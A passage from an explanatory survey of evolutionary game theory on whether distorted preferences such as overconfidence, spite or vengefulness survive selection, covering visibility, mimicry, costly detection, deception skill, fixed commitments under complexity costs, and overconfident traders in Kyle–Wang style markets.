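This invasion starts slowly, because the newcomers gain only when they meet each other. When they make up 1% of a population that believes 14.4, they earn about 0.06 more than the residents on average. A lone firm that believes 15 among accurate, observant rivals gains 2 immediately. The newcomers must also coordinate on a good output, which their preferences don't guarantee. For example, a pair making 6 units each would earn nothing. Overconfidence could therefore spread first and last a long time, but visible beliefs alone don't make it a safe long-run prediction.

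The handshake can work even if agents seldom recognize each other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn 2 from each other and maximizers earn 1. Suppose a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose also that some newcomers don't care which outcome occurs, so they are willing to either cooperate or defect. They cooperate when they recognize their own kind, which each does independently with probability p, and defect otherwise. They earn 1 from maximizers and an average of 1 + p from each other. Any positive p therefore makes mutual defection unstable, even though it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

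Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, calls this kind of result surprising and shows that it depends on how much a signal reveals. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, players may rarely see each other's preferences, but when they do, they see them perfectly. Pardo proves that if the signal is instead almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, no matter how often players receive it.

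Suppose one agent in a thousand is a newcomer, and 60% of newcomers give a certain impression, compared with 50% of other agents. An agent that gives this impression still has only about a 0.12% chance of being a newcomer. A newcomer that cooperated on this evidence would nearly always be cooperating with a defector. A weak signal also does little for an overconfident newcomer, because it gives rivals almost no reason to cut their output. The blurred readings in the earlier example did better because some were conclusive.

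The results change somewhat when the players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. Tu and Juang studied this case using a broader notion of efficiency, Pareto efficiency, which means that no player can gain without another losing. They found that with two populations, a Pareto-efficient strict Nash equilibrium is stable at any degree of visibility. With three or more, it may be unstable, because newcomers in several populations can change their behaviour together and offset losses in some encounters with gains in others.

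### When like meets like

Preferences that depart from self-interest can survive even when hidden, if agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which is the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type. It is 0 if pairs form at random and 1 if each type meets only itself. They argue that values above 0 are common because people tend to deal with relatives, neighbours and others who share their culture, who may have inherited or learned their preferences from the same source.

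In this setting, selection favours an agent that maximizes

(1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ × π(x, x),

where x is the agent's own action, y is the other side's action and π is the true payoff. The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the agent would earn if the other side acted as it does, which Alger and Weibull compare to Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everybody to follow. They call an agent that combines the two aims *homo moralis*.

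This formula works because it also gives a rare newcomer's average true payoff. With probability 1 − σ, a newcomer that chooses x meets a resident, who chooses y. With probability σ, it meets another newcomer, who also chooses x. If the residents already maximize this average, no action gives the newcomer a higher one.

In the two-firm market with σ = 0.25, *homo moralis* firms earn more than a rare payoff maximizer would, even if no firm can see another's preferences. They make about 3.69 units each and earn 17.04. The maximizer would make about 4.10 units and earn 17.25 against a *homo moralis* firm but only 15.57 against another maximizer, for an average of 16.83.

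Selection here favours firms that restrain their output, whereas in the same market, visible beliefs led to overproduction. Rivals don't respond to this restraint, which survives because restrained firms often meet each other. If firms meet at random, σ is 0 and the formula reduces to payoff maximization, consistent with Ok and Vega-Redondo's results.

Alger and Weibull's theorem doesn't make *homo moralis* immune to every newcomer. A type with different preferences but the same behaviour earns just as much, so selection can't remove it. The theorem also assumes that residents have only one best reply to their own equilibrium behaviour.

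### Choosing a partner

Alger and Weibull take the chance of meeting one's own kind as given. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let it depend on whom agents choose as partners. In their model, pairs are stable only if no two agents would both rather leave their partners and play together. They identify a successful type they call parochial efficient. Its members care only about interactions with their own type, and in those they want the highest combined payoff.

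If types are visible, parochial agents pair up with each other. If types are hidden, an agent that proposes leaving current partners to cooperate with someone new may attract an impostor who plans to exploit it. Agents with a milder preference for their own kind still care about what they earn with other types, so this risk can keep them in a bad match. A parochial agent places no value on its payoff with any outsider, so by its own standards it loses nothing if it leaves one outsider and ends up with an impostor. Its willingness to move helps parochial agents match with each other, and their type then earns at least as much true payoff as its competitor.

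Wang and Wu (2026), in a revision of *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, compare this type with one that puts efficient play first and its own payoff second. Both do well when types are visible, but the second can fall behind in many games when types are hidden, because its members stay in poor matches for fear of impostors.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that hidden preferences favour self-interest, because agents who choose their partners partly reveal their preferences by accepting or refusing proposals. The model leaves out the time and cost of searching for partners. It also fits people choosing collaborators better than firms facing competitors, because an overconfident firm usually can't choose a rival that will give way to it.

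## Can an advantageous disposition be faked, and what does detection cost?

An accurate rival produces less when it faces an overconfident firm because it expects that firm's output to be high. It would also produce less against a mimic, a firm that shows the signs of overconfidence without being overconfident. In the two-firm market, a rival that expects the other firm to make 6 units makes 3. The mimic's best reply is to make 4.5 units, which earns it 20.25, while a truly overconfident firm makes 6 and earns 18.

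A firm may have to spend money to convince a rival that it is overconfident, for instance by leasing a factory it doesn't need. An openly accurate firm earns 16, so it would gain from any disguise that cost less than 4.25. But mimics earn more than firms that really are overconfident only if the disguise costs less than 2.25. If it costs 3, an accurate firm is better off faking, but selection still favours real overconfidence.

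Mimics also change how rivals respond to signs of overconfidence. Suppose accurate rivals can't tell mimics from sincere firms, but know that a share s of the firms that look overconfident really are. A rival then does best to make 4 − s units.

| Share of overconfident-looking firms that are sincere | Rival's output | Sincere firm's profit | Mimic's profit before the cost of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
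| 100% | 3 | 18 | 20.25 |
| 75% | 3.25 | 16.89 | 19.14 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 15.81 | 18.06 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 14.77 | 17.02 |
| 0% | 4 | 13.75 | 16 |

A mimic earns 2.25 more than a sincere firm in every row, so if faking costs less than that, the mimics' share grows whatever the mix. Once fewer than about 54% of these firms are sincere, a sincere firm earns less than the 16 it would earn by being openly accurate. When no sincere firms are left, rivals go back to making 4 units and the disguise earns nothing extra.

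In 2001, the economist Larry Samuelson raised this problem as a general objection to the indirect evolutionary approach. Evolution shapes both the signs that reveal preferences and the ability to read them. Gamba (2011) reports in *On the Evolution of Preferences* that Samuelson concluded a model has to explain why preferences are visible instead of assuming that they are.

Gamba looked for a mechanism that doesn't require dispositions to be visible. In her example, two players take turns to stop or pass. If the first player stops at once, she gets 1 and the second gets 0. If she passes and he stops, she gets 0 and he gets 2. If both pass, she can either stop, which gives her 3 and him 1, or pass again, which gives her 2 and him 4. Altruists want the largest total, so they always pass. Selfish players who expect others to stop will stop at their first chance, so they never learn how many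 people would have passed.

If a share q of the population is altruistic and players take each role half the time, altruists earn 3q on average and selfish players earn 0.5 + q. Altruists therefore spread once they make up more than a quarter of the population, even though nobody can recognize them. But this depends on selfish players never experimenting. In a population of altruists, a selfish player who knew how the others behaved would earn 3.5 on average, more than the 3 that altruists earn.

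### Signs that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions make some dispositions visible and hard to fake. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) considers situations in which people would gain from a commitment. A person who blushes when lying is embarrassed at the time, but benefits from being known as a blusher when others decide whom to trust.

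In Frank's model, pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma once. Honest people cooperate even when nobody could punish them for cheating, and dishonest people always cheat. The two types also show different physical signs of emotion, such as posture, breathing or facial expression.

Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, points out that the model includes honest people with honest signs and dishonest people with dishonest signs, but no cheats who look honest. If such cheats enter and nobody can tell them from honest people, they drive cooperation to extinction. Biologists know this as a weakness of "green beards", Richard Dawkins's name for a visible marker whose bearers help one another, because a mutation that keeps the marker but removes the helpfulness does better than the original.

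Koliofotis defends Frank by arguing that a social emotion causes both the sign and the behaviour. If sympathy makes people cooperate and also shows in their faces, a mutation that removed the sympathy would change their faces too. This makes it less likely that a mutation would produce cheats who look sympathetic but aren't, but someone could still produce the same expression in another way, as an actor does. Koliofotis also leaves open which emotions have distinctive signs and whether observers can recognize them better than by guessing.

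*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) defends the narrower claim that emotions can commit people in assurance games, though not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, so an emotional sign only has to reassure. A prisoner's dilemma gives people a reason to cheat anyone they have reassured, and therefore to fake the sign.

### Why checking undermines itself

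People can also check whether the signs are genuine. Frank assumes that cooperators bear a cost to recognize each other and, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, uses that cost to explain why defectors survive.

Suppose two cooperators who meet earn 4 each, two defectors who meet earn 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 6 while the cooperator earns nothing. A cooperator can give up 1 unit of payoff to identify other cooperators and deal only with them, which leaves it with 3. The defectors can then deal only with each other and earn 2, so cooperators spread.

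Once more than three-quarters of people cooperate, however, a cooperator who accepts any partner earns more than 3 on average, so checking is no longer worthwhile. If cooperators stop checking, defectors earn more than 5 and multiply until checking is worthwhile again. The population settles at 75% cooperators, with just enough checking to keep defectors from earning more than cooperators.

Fewer defectors remain when checking takes less from a cooperator's payoff, but they never disappear. If checking reduces that payoff by 0.2, the population settles at 95% cooperators. If it reduces the payoff by more than 2, cooperators who check earn less than defectors do with each other, and cooperation can't become established this way.

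Güth and Kliemt studied trust games in which players can buy information about a partner's type. In the trust game described earlier, refusing earns a woman 0.5, while trusting a man earns her 1 if he has a conscience and nothing otherwise. Suppose she can find out whether he has a conscience for 0.05. She should buy the information when between 10% and 90% of men have one. Above 90% she does better to trust everyone, and below 10% to trust nobody.

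When all women check, only men with a conscience earn anything, so conscience spreads until 90% of men have one. At that point, men with and without a conscience earn the same if 40% of women check. But if fewer than 10% of men start with a conscience, no woman checks, and those men gain nothing from having one. Checking is worth at most 0.25, whatever the mix of men, so no woman checks if the price is higher.

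Rivals in the two-firm market have much less reason to check than women in the trust game. If firms know when a rival has checked them, the rival gains s(1 − s) from checking, where s is again the sincere share. This gain is also never more than 0.25. When half of the firms are sincere, a rival that doesn't check already earns 12.25, so checking adds only about 2%. In the trust game, 0.25 is half of what a woman earns without the information when half of the men have a conscience. Inspection therefore does little to protect overconfident firms.

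Repeated competition gives better protection against mimics because a rival sees a firm's output at no extra cost. A mimic that makes 4.5 units reveals itself. If it must keep making 6 units to be convincing, it earns 18, the same as a sincere firm.

### How well people predict cooperation

Experiments have tested whether people can tell if others will cooperate. *Altruists with Green Beards* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) discusses experiments in which subjects met face to face and could make promises before playing a prisoner's dilemma. They then predicted their partner's choice better than chance.

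Some researchers took this as support for Frank's theory. Fehr and Fischbacher disagreed because selfish subjects still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect their partner to. They also showed that the presence of conditional cooperators makes choices in the game predictable.

With the payoffs from the checking example, cooperators can judge partners better than chance and still earn less than defectors. Suppose cooperators judge each partner correctly with the same probability, whatever the partner's type, and cooperate only with those they judge to be cooperators. In a population divided equally between cooperators and defectors, cooperators earn more only if they are right more than 75% of the time. At 60% accuracy, cooperators earn an average of 2.2 and defectors earn 2.8. Even when almost everyone is a cooperator, they need to be right more than two-thirds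 of the time to earn more.

Frank accepts that income is the right test. In his reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), he restates his rule that economists should add a taste to their models only if they can plausibly show that it doesn't hinder people in competing for resources. The selfish subjects' higher earnings therefore damage his theory more than a low rate of correct predictions would.

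### Vengeance with imperfect recognition

Recognition may not need to be perfect if mistakes also deter cheats. *Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2006) studies a trust game in which both players get 0 if one refuses to deal and 1 if trust is honoured. If trust is betrayed, the betrayer gets 2 and the victim gets −1, but the victim can then give up some of their own payoff to reduce the betrayer's.

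In the numerical example, a vengeful victim gives up 2 units of payoff to make the betrayer lose 4, while an unvengeful victim does nothing. People misread a player's type 10% of the time, and intended actions go wrong 5% of the time. If more than 75% of potential victims are vengeful, nobody deliberately betrays even someone who looks mild, because there is at least a one in four chance that the person is vengeful. The expected loss from revenge is then at least 1, which cancels the gain from betrayal.

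Unvengeful people do better in that situation, earning 0.855 against 0.760 for vengeful people, who still lose some of their payoff avenging accidental betrayals. When vengeful people make up less than 75% of the population, people who look mild become targets and vengeful people do better. In the equilibrium just below that point, vengeful people earn 0.665 and unvengeful people earn nothing. Selection therefore pushes the vengeful share towards 75%. But if that share is below about 3.6%, the population can get stuck in an equilibrium where nobody trusts anybody.

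Friedman and Singh also let the strength of vengeance evolve, assuming that a stronger taste for revenge is easier to see. For a wide range of costs and error rates, they found exactly one long-run equilibrium with trust, in which vengeful and unvengeful people both survive and earn the same. If people become better at reading each other, selection favours milder vengeance. Mildly vengeful people are harder to tell from unvengeful ones, so people misread each other more often in the new equilibrium.

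In this model, unvengeful people benefit from other people's caution without disguising themselves, but a perfect disguise would be worth much more. *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (Friedman and Singh, 2003) estimates its value with a formula. With the example's error rate and strength of revenge, the formula gives an unvengeful mimic about 0.15 more than a vengeful person. The mimic would also earn about 0.95 more than an unvengeful person without a disguise.

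They call this the Viceroy problem, after a butterfly that resembles the toxic monarch. In their account, the resemblance protects viceroys from birds without the harm of eating toxic plants. Once viceroys are common, hungry birds benefit from tasting butterflies and spitting out the bad ones. The two species can then coexist if monarchs survive being spat out.

Friedman and Singh suggest three ways for human groups to counter mimics. A group can use signals that are harder for an impostor to produce, such as tattoos that only tough people can bear to get. It can move away from the mimics or change its markers. Or it can punish outsiders who copy it, as higher castes in Indian villages have done by enforcing dress codes.

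Within a small group, repeated dealings and gossip soon reveal who is really vengeful. Outsiders know only the group's reputation, so each member is tempted to benefit from it without taking revenge themselves. The group can counter this by lowering the status of members who are less vengeful than its norm requires, since status affects who gets land or marriage partners. Friedman and Singh (2006) still regard mimicry as an unsolved problem for large populations without such groups.

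### When the ability to deceive evolves

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) responds to Samuelson most directly, by letting preferences evolve together with the skill to hide them. Each agent has a level of cognitive skill, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two agents meet, the more skilled one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. If it fails, or the two are equally skilled, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

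Whether deceivers can invade depends on the effective cost of deception, which is the cost of a skill level divided by its chance of deceiving an agent at the lowest level. If several skill levels are possible, the lowest ratio is the one to use. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a successful deceiver gets 3 from a cooperator instead of 2, a gain of 1. If a skill costs 0.3 and works a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 1.2, which exceeds the gain, so cooperation is stable. If it works half the time, the effective cost is 0.6 and skilled deceivers can invade.

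Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games where a player can punish the other, a stable population exists only if the gain from cheating is no greater than the effective cost of deception. In a stable population, everyone chooses the action that gives the highest combined payoff, and everyone has the lowest level of skill, because extra skill would lower their payoff without bringing any benefit. If the gain from cheating exceeds the effective cost of deception, no population is stable. They conjecture that the population would then cycle between periods when almost everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when agents of different skill levels exploit one another.

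Skill can persist in games of pure conflict even when it leaves everyone worse off. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and a skilled player always beats an unskilled one. If having the skill subtracts 1 from a player's payoff and 90% of players have it, both types average −0.9. Without the skill, everyone would average zero. Skilled players mostly meet and draw with each other. Anyone who gave up the skill would avoid the deduction but lose to every skilled opponent.

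The theorem assumes a very powerful form of deception, in which victims don't become more sceptical after being lied to, though most people would. Heller and Mohlin expect their stable states to survive if deception is weaker, because skill would then bring a smaller advantage. The results are more sensitive to the assumption that equally skilled agents always see each other's preferences. If they sometimes fail to, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable however costly deception is.

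In the two-firm market with a fixed list of possible outputs, combined profit is highest when each firm produces 3 units. A firm that deceives a rival producing 3 units gains 2.25, the same as a mimic's lead. Under their condition, restraint is therefore stable only if the effective cost of deception is at least 2.25. If it is, and firms of equal skill always see each other's preferences, the market can settle on 3 units each, but not on the higher outputs of mutual overconfidence.

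## Does selection favour distorted preferences or fixed behaviour?

A firm with accurate beliefs could make its rival cut back, as an overconfident firm does, by visibly committing to a large output whatever its rival is like. Most of the models described so far leave out such fixed-action strategies. Their agents differ in what they want or believe, but each still plays a best reply given its own preferences and beliefs.

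Suppose one firm in the two-firm market always makes 6 units and its rival knows this. A payoff-maximizing rival makes 3 units, so the stubborn firm earns 18 and the maximizer earns 9. An overconfident firm, which believes the price is 15 minus total output when it is actually 12 minus total output, gets the same result against a maximizer. But when two overconfident firms meet, each allows for the other's high output and makes only 5 units. Two stubborn firms still make 6 each, which drives the price to zero, so neither earns anything. The table shows the profit of the firm named on the left.

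| | Accurate rival | Rival that believes 15 | Rival that always makes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate firm** | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| **Firm that believes 15** | 18 | 10 | 6.75 |
| **Firm that always makes 6** | 18 | 9 | 0 |

When a share s of firms are stubborn and the rest are accurate, stubborn firms earn 18 − 18s on average and accurate firms earn 16 − 7s. Stubborn firms earn more than accurate firms when s is below 2/11 and less when it is above, so selection holds their share at 2/11. Every firm then averages about 14.7, less than the 16 that accurate firms earn when no firms are stubborn.

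If a few overconfident firms entered this mixed population, they would earn about 15.95 on average and eventually displace both other types. Overconfident firms earn at least as much as stubborn firms against every kind of rival, and more against stubborn or overconfident ones.

The share of 2/11 also depends on 6 being the only fixed output available. A firm that always made 5 units would earn about 15.2 in the same mixture. But no fixed output except 4 can take over completely, because a payoff maximizer facing a firm with any other fixed output earns more than a second firm with that same output would.

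Fixed behaviour can also be a defence against distorted preferences. If a firm always makes 4 units, an overconfident rival makes 5.5 and earns only 13.75, the same as it would if nobody could see its overconfidence. Whether distorted preferences survive therefore depends partly on whether other agents can refuse to respond to them.

### Preferences and fixed actions in one population

Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit research group, studied this problem in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, using a model with two kinds of strategy. A behavioural strategy plays one action against everybody. A rational strategy gives the other agent's payoff some weight w, positive or negative, and plays a best reply to a behavioural strategy's fixed action given that weight. Two rational strategies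 play the Nash equilibrium for their weights. Every agent can see which strategy it faces.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' main example is Bester and Güth's game, which includes the two-firm market. When agents could differ only in their weights, a spiteful weight of −1/3 was the only evolutionarily stable outcome in that market. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no strategy is evolutionarily stable once fixed actions are also available. Some strategies are still neutrally stable, meaning that a few newcomers can do as well as the residents but not better. In the two-firm market, the two neutrally stable strategies are always making 4 units and having a weight of −1/3.

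No firm can earn more than 16 against one that always makes 4 units, but a payoff maximizer also earns 16 by making 4 units itself. Spiteful firms make 4.5 units each and earn 13.5. A newcomer's earnings against them depend only on its output, because they respond to a given output in the same way whether it comes from a preference or a commitment. So if no preference can earn a newcomer more than 13.5, no fixed output can either. But a firm that always makes 4.5 units also earns 13.5 against them, without caring about its rival.

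Such ties allow random drift, which can undo both outcomes. The proof does not cover this because it compares a population that uses a single strategy with one kind of newcomer at a time. Suppose some firms that always make 4.5 units drift into the spiteful population. They never cut output in response to a rival, so spite towards them only loses money, and slightly less spiteful newcomers now do better than the residents. Once the fixed firms exceed about 49% of the population, even a pure payoff maximizer would do better than the residents. If payoff maximizers drift into a population that always makes 4 units, a newcomer committed to slightly more than 4 can profit because the maximizers cut their output in response.

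### When thinking costs something

DiGiovanni and colleagues break the tie by penalizing complexity. Within a single game, working out a best reply to each opponent takes more effort than repeating one action, so they subtract a small penalty from the payoff of every rational strategy. The only stable strategy left is the fixed action that payoff maximizers would choose against each other, which is 4 units in the two-firm market.

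If the cost is 0.01, a payoff maximizer among firms that always make 4 units earns 15.99, while those firms earn 16. Spiteful firms earn 13.49 against each other, and a newcomer that always makes 4.5 units earns 13.50 against them. The result holds for any positive cost, because the earnings in each comparison would be equal without it.

The answer does depend on which strategy takes fewer resources. The model lets agents commit to an action and prove that they have without using any resources, whereas Schelling's house buyer needed an enforceable bet with a third party. If making a visible commitment takes more resources than calculating a best reply, the tie breaks against fixed behaviour, so the spiteful population can keep out fixed-action newcomers, and payoff maximizers can invade the firms that always make 4 units.

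Complexity costs also affect the secret handshake, which DiGiovanni and colleagues argue is even more complex because it has to select one equilibrium with residents and another with fellow newcomers. A lone newcomer incurs the added complexity cost without any benefit, so it can't invade a population that plays the fixed action.

That reply is weaker against newcomers who arrive in a group. In the two-firm market, two newcomers paired together would each earn 18. If their strategy costs 0.01, newcomers do better than firms that always make 4 units once they make up more than 0.5% of the population.

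Stubbornness has more scope in bargaining than in the two-firm market, because many divisions of a sum can be an equilibrium. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, added obstinate players, who never change their demands, to a standard bargaining model. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, asked whether selection would keep such players around if rational players' sophistication reduced their payoffs. They found that a stable population must include some obstinate players, however small the reduction.

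A likely reason is the same tie as before. If everyone were rational and reached the same agreement, a newcomer could insist on that share and avoid the effort of thinking. But Abreu and Sethi assume that bargainers can't see each other's types, so obstinacy, unlike overconfidence, can survive without being visible.

Their theory restricts which obstinate types can coexist and how common they and the rational players can be, but it restricts how well bargaining goes less tightly. In a working paper of the same title, Abreu and Sethi (2001) report stable outcomes ranging from immediate agreement to the loss of almost everything being divided, with obstinate players most common at the two extremes. Friedman and Singh note that the model has a continuum of equilibria, so the cost of rationality alone doesn't determine how much stubbornness to expect.

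In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2025) lets stubborn bargainers choose their demand but not retreat from it. She takes the proportion of stubborn bargainers in the population as given. If it is large, the two sides either agree at once or make high demands and hold out so long that both end up with almost nothing. The second outcome resembles two stubborn firms meeting at a price of zero.

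Obstinate players can also protect a fair agreement. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen models a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Obstinate agents each stick to one demand, while responsive agents see an opponent's demand and accept whatever is left. Two responsive agents split the money equally. In the stable populations, more than half of the agents obstinately demand half and the rest are responsive.

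The obstinate majority, who insist on half, keep greedier agents out. An agent who always demands 90% gets it from responsive opponents but gets nothing from obstinate ones. If 60% of the population is obstinate, the greedy agent averages 36% of the money, while everyone else gets 50%. If only 40% is obstinate, the greedy agent averages 54% and can invade.

However, nothing in the model keeps the obstinate share above half, because obstinate and responsive agents earn the same until a greedy agent arrives. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 agents who copied successful strategies and occasionally switched at random over 50,000 periods. When every strategy was obstinate, the population soon settled on equal shares. Adding the responsive strategy led to repeated spells of disagreement and unequal demands. Earlier proofs that each stable population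 can resist a small disturbance did not rule this out, because many small disturbances can add up.

### Many games instead of one

A fixed action is easy to use in one game but may be useless in the next. For example, an output of 4 units, which is right for the two-firm market, is wrong if the market doubles in size. An agent that relies on fixed actions therefore has to learn a new one for each situation and recognize when to use it, whereas an agent with a goal can apply the same goal everywhere.

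DiGiovanni and colleagues represent this with a second penalty. An agent with fixed actions incurs it once for each different action it uses. A rational agent incurs it only once, for its weight on the other's payoff, but also incurs the penalty for rationality. If each game needs a different action, the rational agent's total is lower over two games when the penalty for rationality is less than the second penalty, and over eleven games when it is less than ten times the second penalty. However, using the same weight in every game is a compromise, because altruism does better in some games and spite in others.

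They tested the trade-off in simulations with 10 agents and 30 rounds. In each round, an agent usually switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen opponent, but it switched to a random strategy with a probability that started at 1% and later fell to zero. The agents played two versions of Bester and Güth's game, with m = 1 and different values of k, the effect of one agent's effort on the other's return. The cost of rationality was 0.00001.

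In one experiment, the two values of k were 0.5 and −0.5. With no penalty on fixed actions, most populations played the same actions as payoff maximizers. At a penalty of 0.0015, every population converged to a rational strategy that placed some weight on the other player's payoff. At intermediate penalties, populations alternated between payoff maximizers and fixed-action agents that exploited them.

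Such a small charge was enough because that advantage is also small. If the two games are equally common, the best pair of fixed actions earns about 0.0013 more against a payoff maximizer than another maximizer would, so a second charge of 0.0015 wipes out the gain. That charge is only about 0.5% of what maximizers earn in these games, but it is 150 times the assumed cost of rationality.

DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistic. They defend it by treating rationality as a general procedure that takes effort to develop only once, while learning separate rules and telling when each applies takes repeated effort. In most of the experiments, they also set the penalty at about the lowest level that made rational strategies win almost every time. The simulations therefore show what follows if separate rules carry a large enough penalty, but they don't establish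 that the rules do.

Which preferences won depended on the mix of games:

- With equal numbers of games at k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, the surviving agents were altruistic. Commitment pays more in the first game, where it adds about 0.0020 against a maximizer, than in the second, where it adds about 0.0007. When 70% of the games had the negative value, the weight was close to zero.
- When a game with strong negative effects (k = −0.75) was combined with one with weak positive effects (k = 0.05), agents became spiteful even if the first game was uncommon. Raising its share above about 10% made little further difference.
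- When one game had almost no effect between agents and the other's k was between −0.1 and 0.1, the winning weight was about zero. If the two games were nearly identical, or one of them hardly ever came up, a single fixed action won.

More rationality did not always increase the population's total payoff. When 90% of the games had k = −0.5, the complexity penalty that made rational strategies win also brought total payoffs close to their lowest level, because the winning strategies were spiteful. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that complexity penalties might similarly affect the preferences of AI agents trained together.

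Entirely new situations also favour reasoning about opponents over memorizing responses. Vervet monkeys on the losing side of a fight sometimes give the leopard alarm call, and all the monkeys scatter. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may have once made the call by accident and found that it worked. Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, compare these two ways of learning.

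In their model, players move in turn, and new outcomes keep appearing. Players know how much they value each outcome but not how much others value it. Naive players treat every unfamiliar game as a fresh problem and consider only their own payoffs. Sophisticated players infer others' preferences from their choices and use that knowledge in new games.

In the simplest version, one player chooses left or right and then another chooses between two outcomes. With 100 possible outcomes, the first player has to learn the second's preferences over 4,950 pairs, but there are 100 million ways to arrange four outcomes into a game. Robalino and Robson assume that the number of games played before the next new outcome appears grows as a power of the number of outcomes. If that power is between 1 and 3, sophisticated players learn nearly all the preferences they need, while naive players keep meeting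 unfamiliar games. The sophisticated players who make the best use of what they learn then take over.

This holds even if sophistication lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount in every game, provided the amount is small enough. If new outcomes arrive too quickly, neither type can learn fast enough, and if they arrive too slowly, naive players have already seen most of the games they face. In both cases the lower payoff could give naive players the advantage. Robalino and Robson add that naive players may need more memory, because they have to remember whole games instead of pairwise preferences. Accounting for that would strengthen the case for sophistication.

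The players who win in this model maximize their true payoffs. Each belongs to a large population and meets new opponents at random, so no individual can gain by changing what others believe about its preferences. The model supports the claim that general reasoning beats a collection of fixed responses, but not the claim that distorted preferences beat accurate ones. It does help explain why rivals that a distorted preference could influence would exist.

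## Do overconfident traders earn more than rational ones?

In several models of financial markets, overconfident traders earn more than rational ones. Overconfident traders in these models overestimate the accuracy of their information (overprecision), while rational traders judge it correctly. In some models, the overconfident earn more because other informed traders see their overconfidence and trade less, as the accurate firm did in the two-firm market. In others, they take on more risk than rational traders would and earn more for bearing it.

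### Two funds and a market maker

Kyle and Wang (1997) brought the commitment argument to finance in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*. In their model, two funds have private information about what a share will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell the share for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. They all send their orders to a market maker, a dealer who fills them at a single price. She sees only the total and sets the price equal to the share's expected value given that total. A surplus of buy orders may come from funds with good news or from noise traders, so she raises the price only part of the way to what the good news would justify.

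Each fund knows how confident the other is. The "agreement to disagree" in the title means that neither fund changes its view on learning that the other's is different.

A fund receives a signal equal to the share's true value plus a random error. If the error and the value have the same variance, a rational trader who sees a signal 24 above the previous estimate raises his own estimate by half of that, or 12. An overprecise trader who thinks the error's variance is 60% of its actual size gives the signal a weight of 1/1.6 instead of 1/2, so he raises his estimate by 15.

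Those are the two numbers from the two-firm market, and the trading problem can be made identical to it. If both funds see the same signal, as in *Public Information and Heuristic Trade* (Fischer and Verrecchia, 1999), and the price rises by 1 for each unit ordered, a fund that buys x units while the other buys y earns x(12 − x − y) on average. As in the two-firm market, the overconfident fund buys 6 units and earns 18. Its rational rival buys 3 and earns 9, because it expects the larger order to push up the price. After bad news, they sell in the same proportions.

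The market maker also responds to overconfidence, which changes this result. She knows that one fund exaggerates, so she infers less from an order of any given size and moves the price about 8% less per unit. Both funds then trade about 9% more. Averaged over all signals, the overconfident fund now earns 19.6 and its rival 9.8, on a scale where two rational funds would earn 16 each.

The market maker breaks even on average, so the funds' profits come entirely from the noise traders, who lose less when orders move the price less. The funds' combined profit therefore falls from 32 to 29.4. The overconfident fund still gains, because it takes two-thirds of the total instead of half. If it were the only informed fund, the same overconfidence would cut its profit by about 3%, because it would have no rival to take profit from.

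Kyle and Wang also let each fund choose its manager. In the shared-signal example, if overconfident managers overreact by 25%, the funds earn these profits, with the first fund's listed first:

| | Second fund hires a rational manager | Second fund hires an overconfident manager |
|---|---|---|
| **First fund hires a rational manager** | 16, 16 | 9.8, 19.6 |
| **First fund hires an overconfident manager** | 19.6, 9.8 | 12.6, 12.6 |

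This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two firms, and Kyle and Wang found that it arises for some parameter values. In the example, it arises whenever the available managers overreact by less than 5/11 (about 45%), which means they believe the error's variance is more than 37.5% of its true value. If the managers were slightly more overconfident, only one fund would hire an overconfident manager.

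If both managers overreacted by 50% or more, the market would have no equilibrium. *Irrational Market Makers* (Germain, Rousseau and Vanhems, 2013) describes this kind of breakdown, in which the traders want to trade unlimited amounts and the market maker, who discounts their orders heavily, wants to let them.

### When the funds know different things

A shared signal makes commitment look stronger than it usually is, because each fund can work out exactly what the other will order. Benos (1998), in *Aggressiveness and Survival of Overconfident Traders*, studied imperfectly correlated signals and still found that moderately overconfident traders can earn more than rational ones. He attributed this to a first-mover advantage rather than excessive risk-taking.

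The advantage can be much smaller, though, when each trader's signal has its own independent error. Germain and colleagues give profit formulas for this case, which they call qualitatively identical to Kyle and Wang's. With the same two funds, the same overconfidence, and an error still as variable as the share's value, the overconfident fund reacts 27% more strongly to its signal than a rational fund would at a given sensitivity of the price to orders, but its rival reacts only 7% less strongly. With a shared signal, the figures were 50% and 25%.

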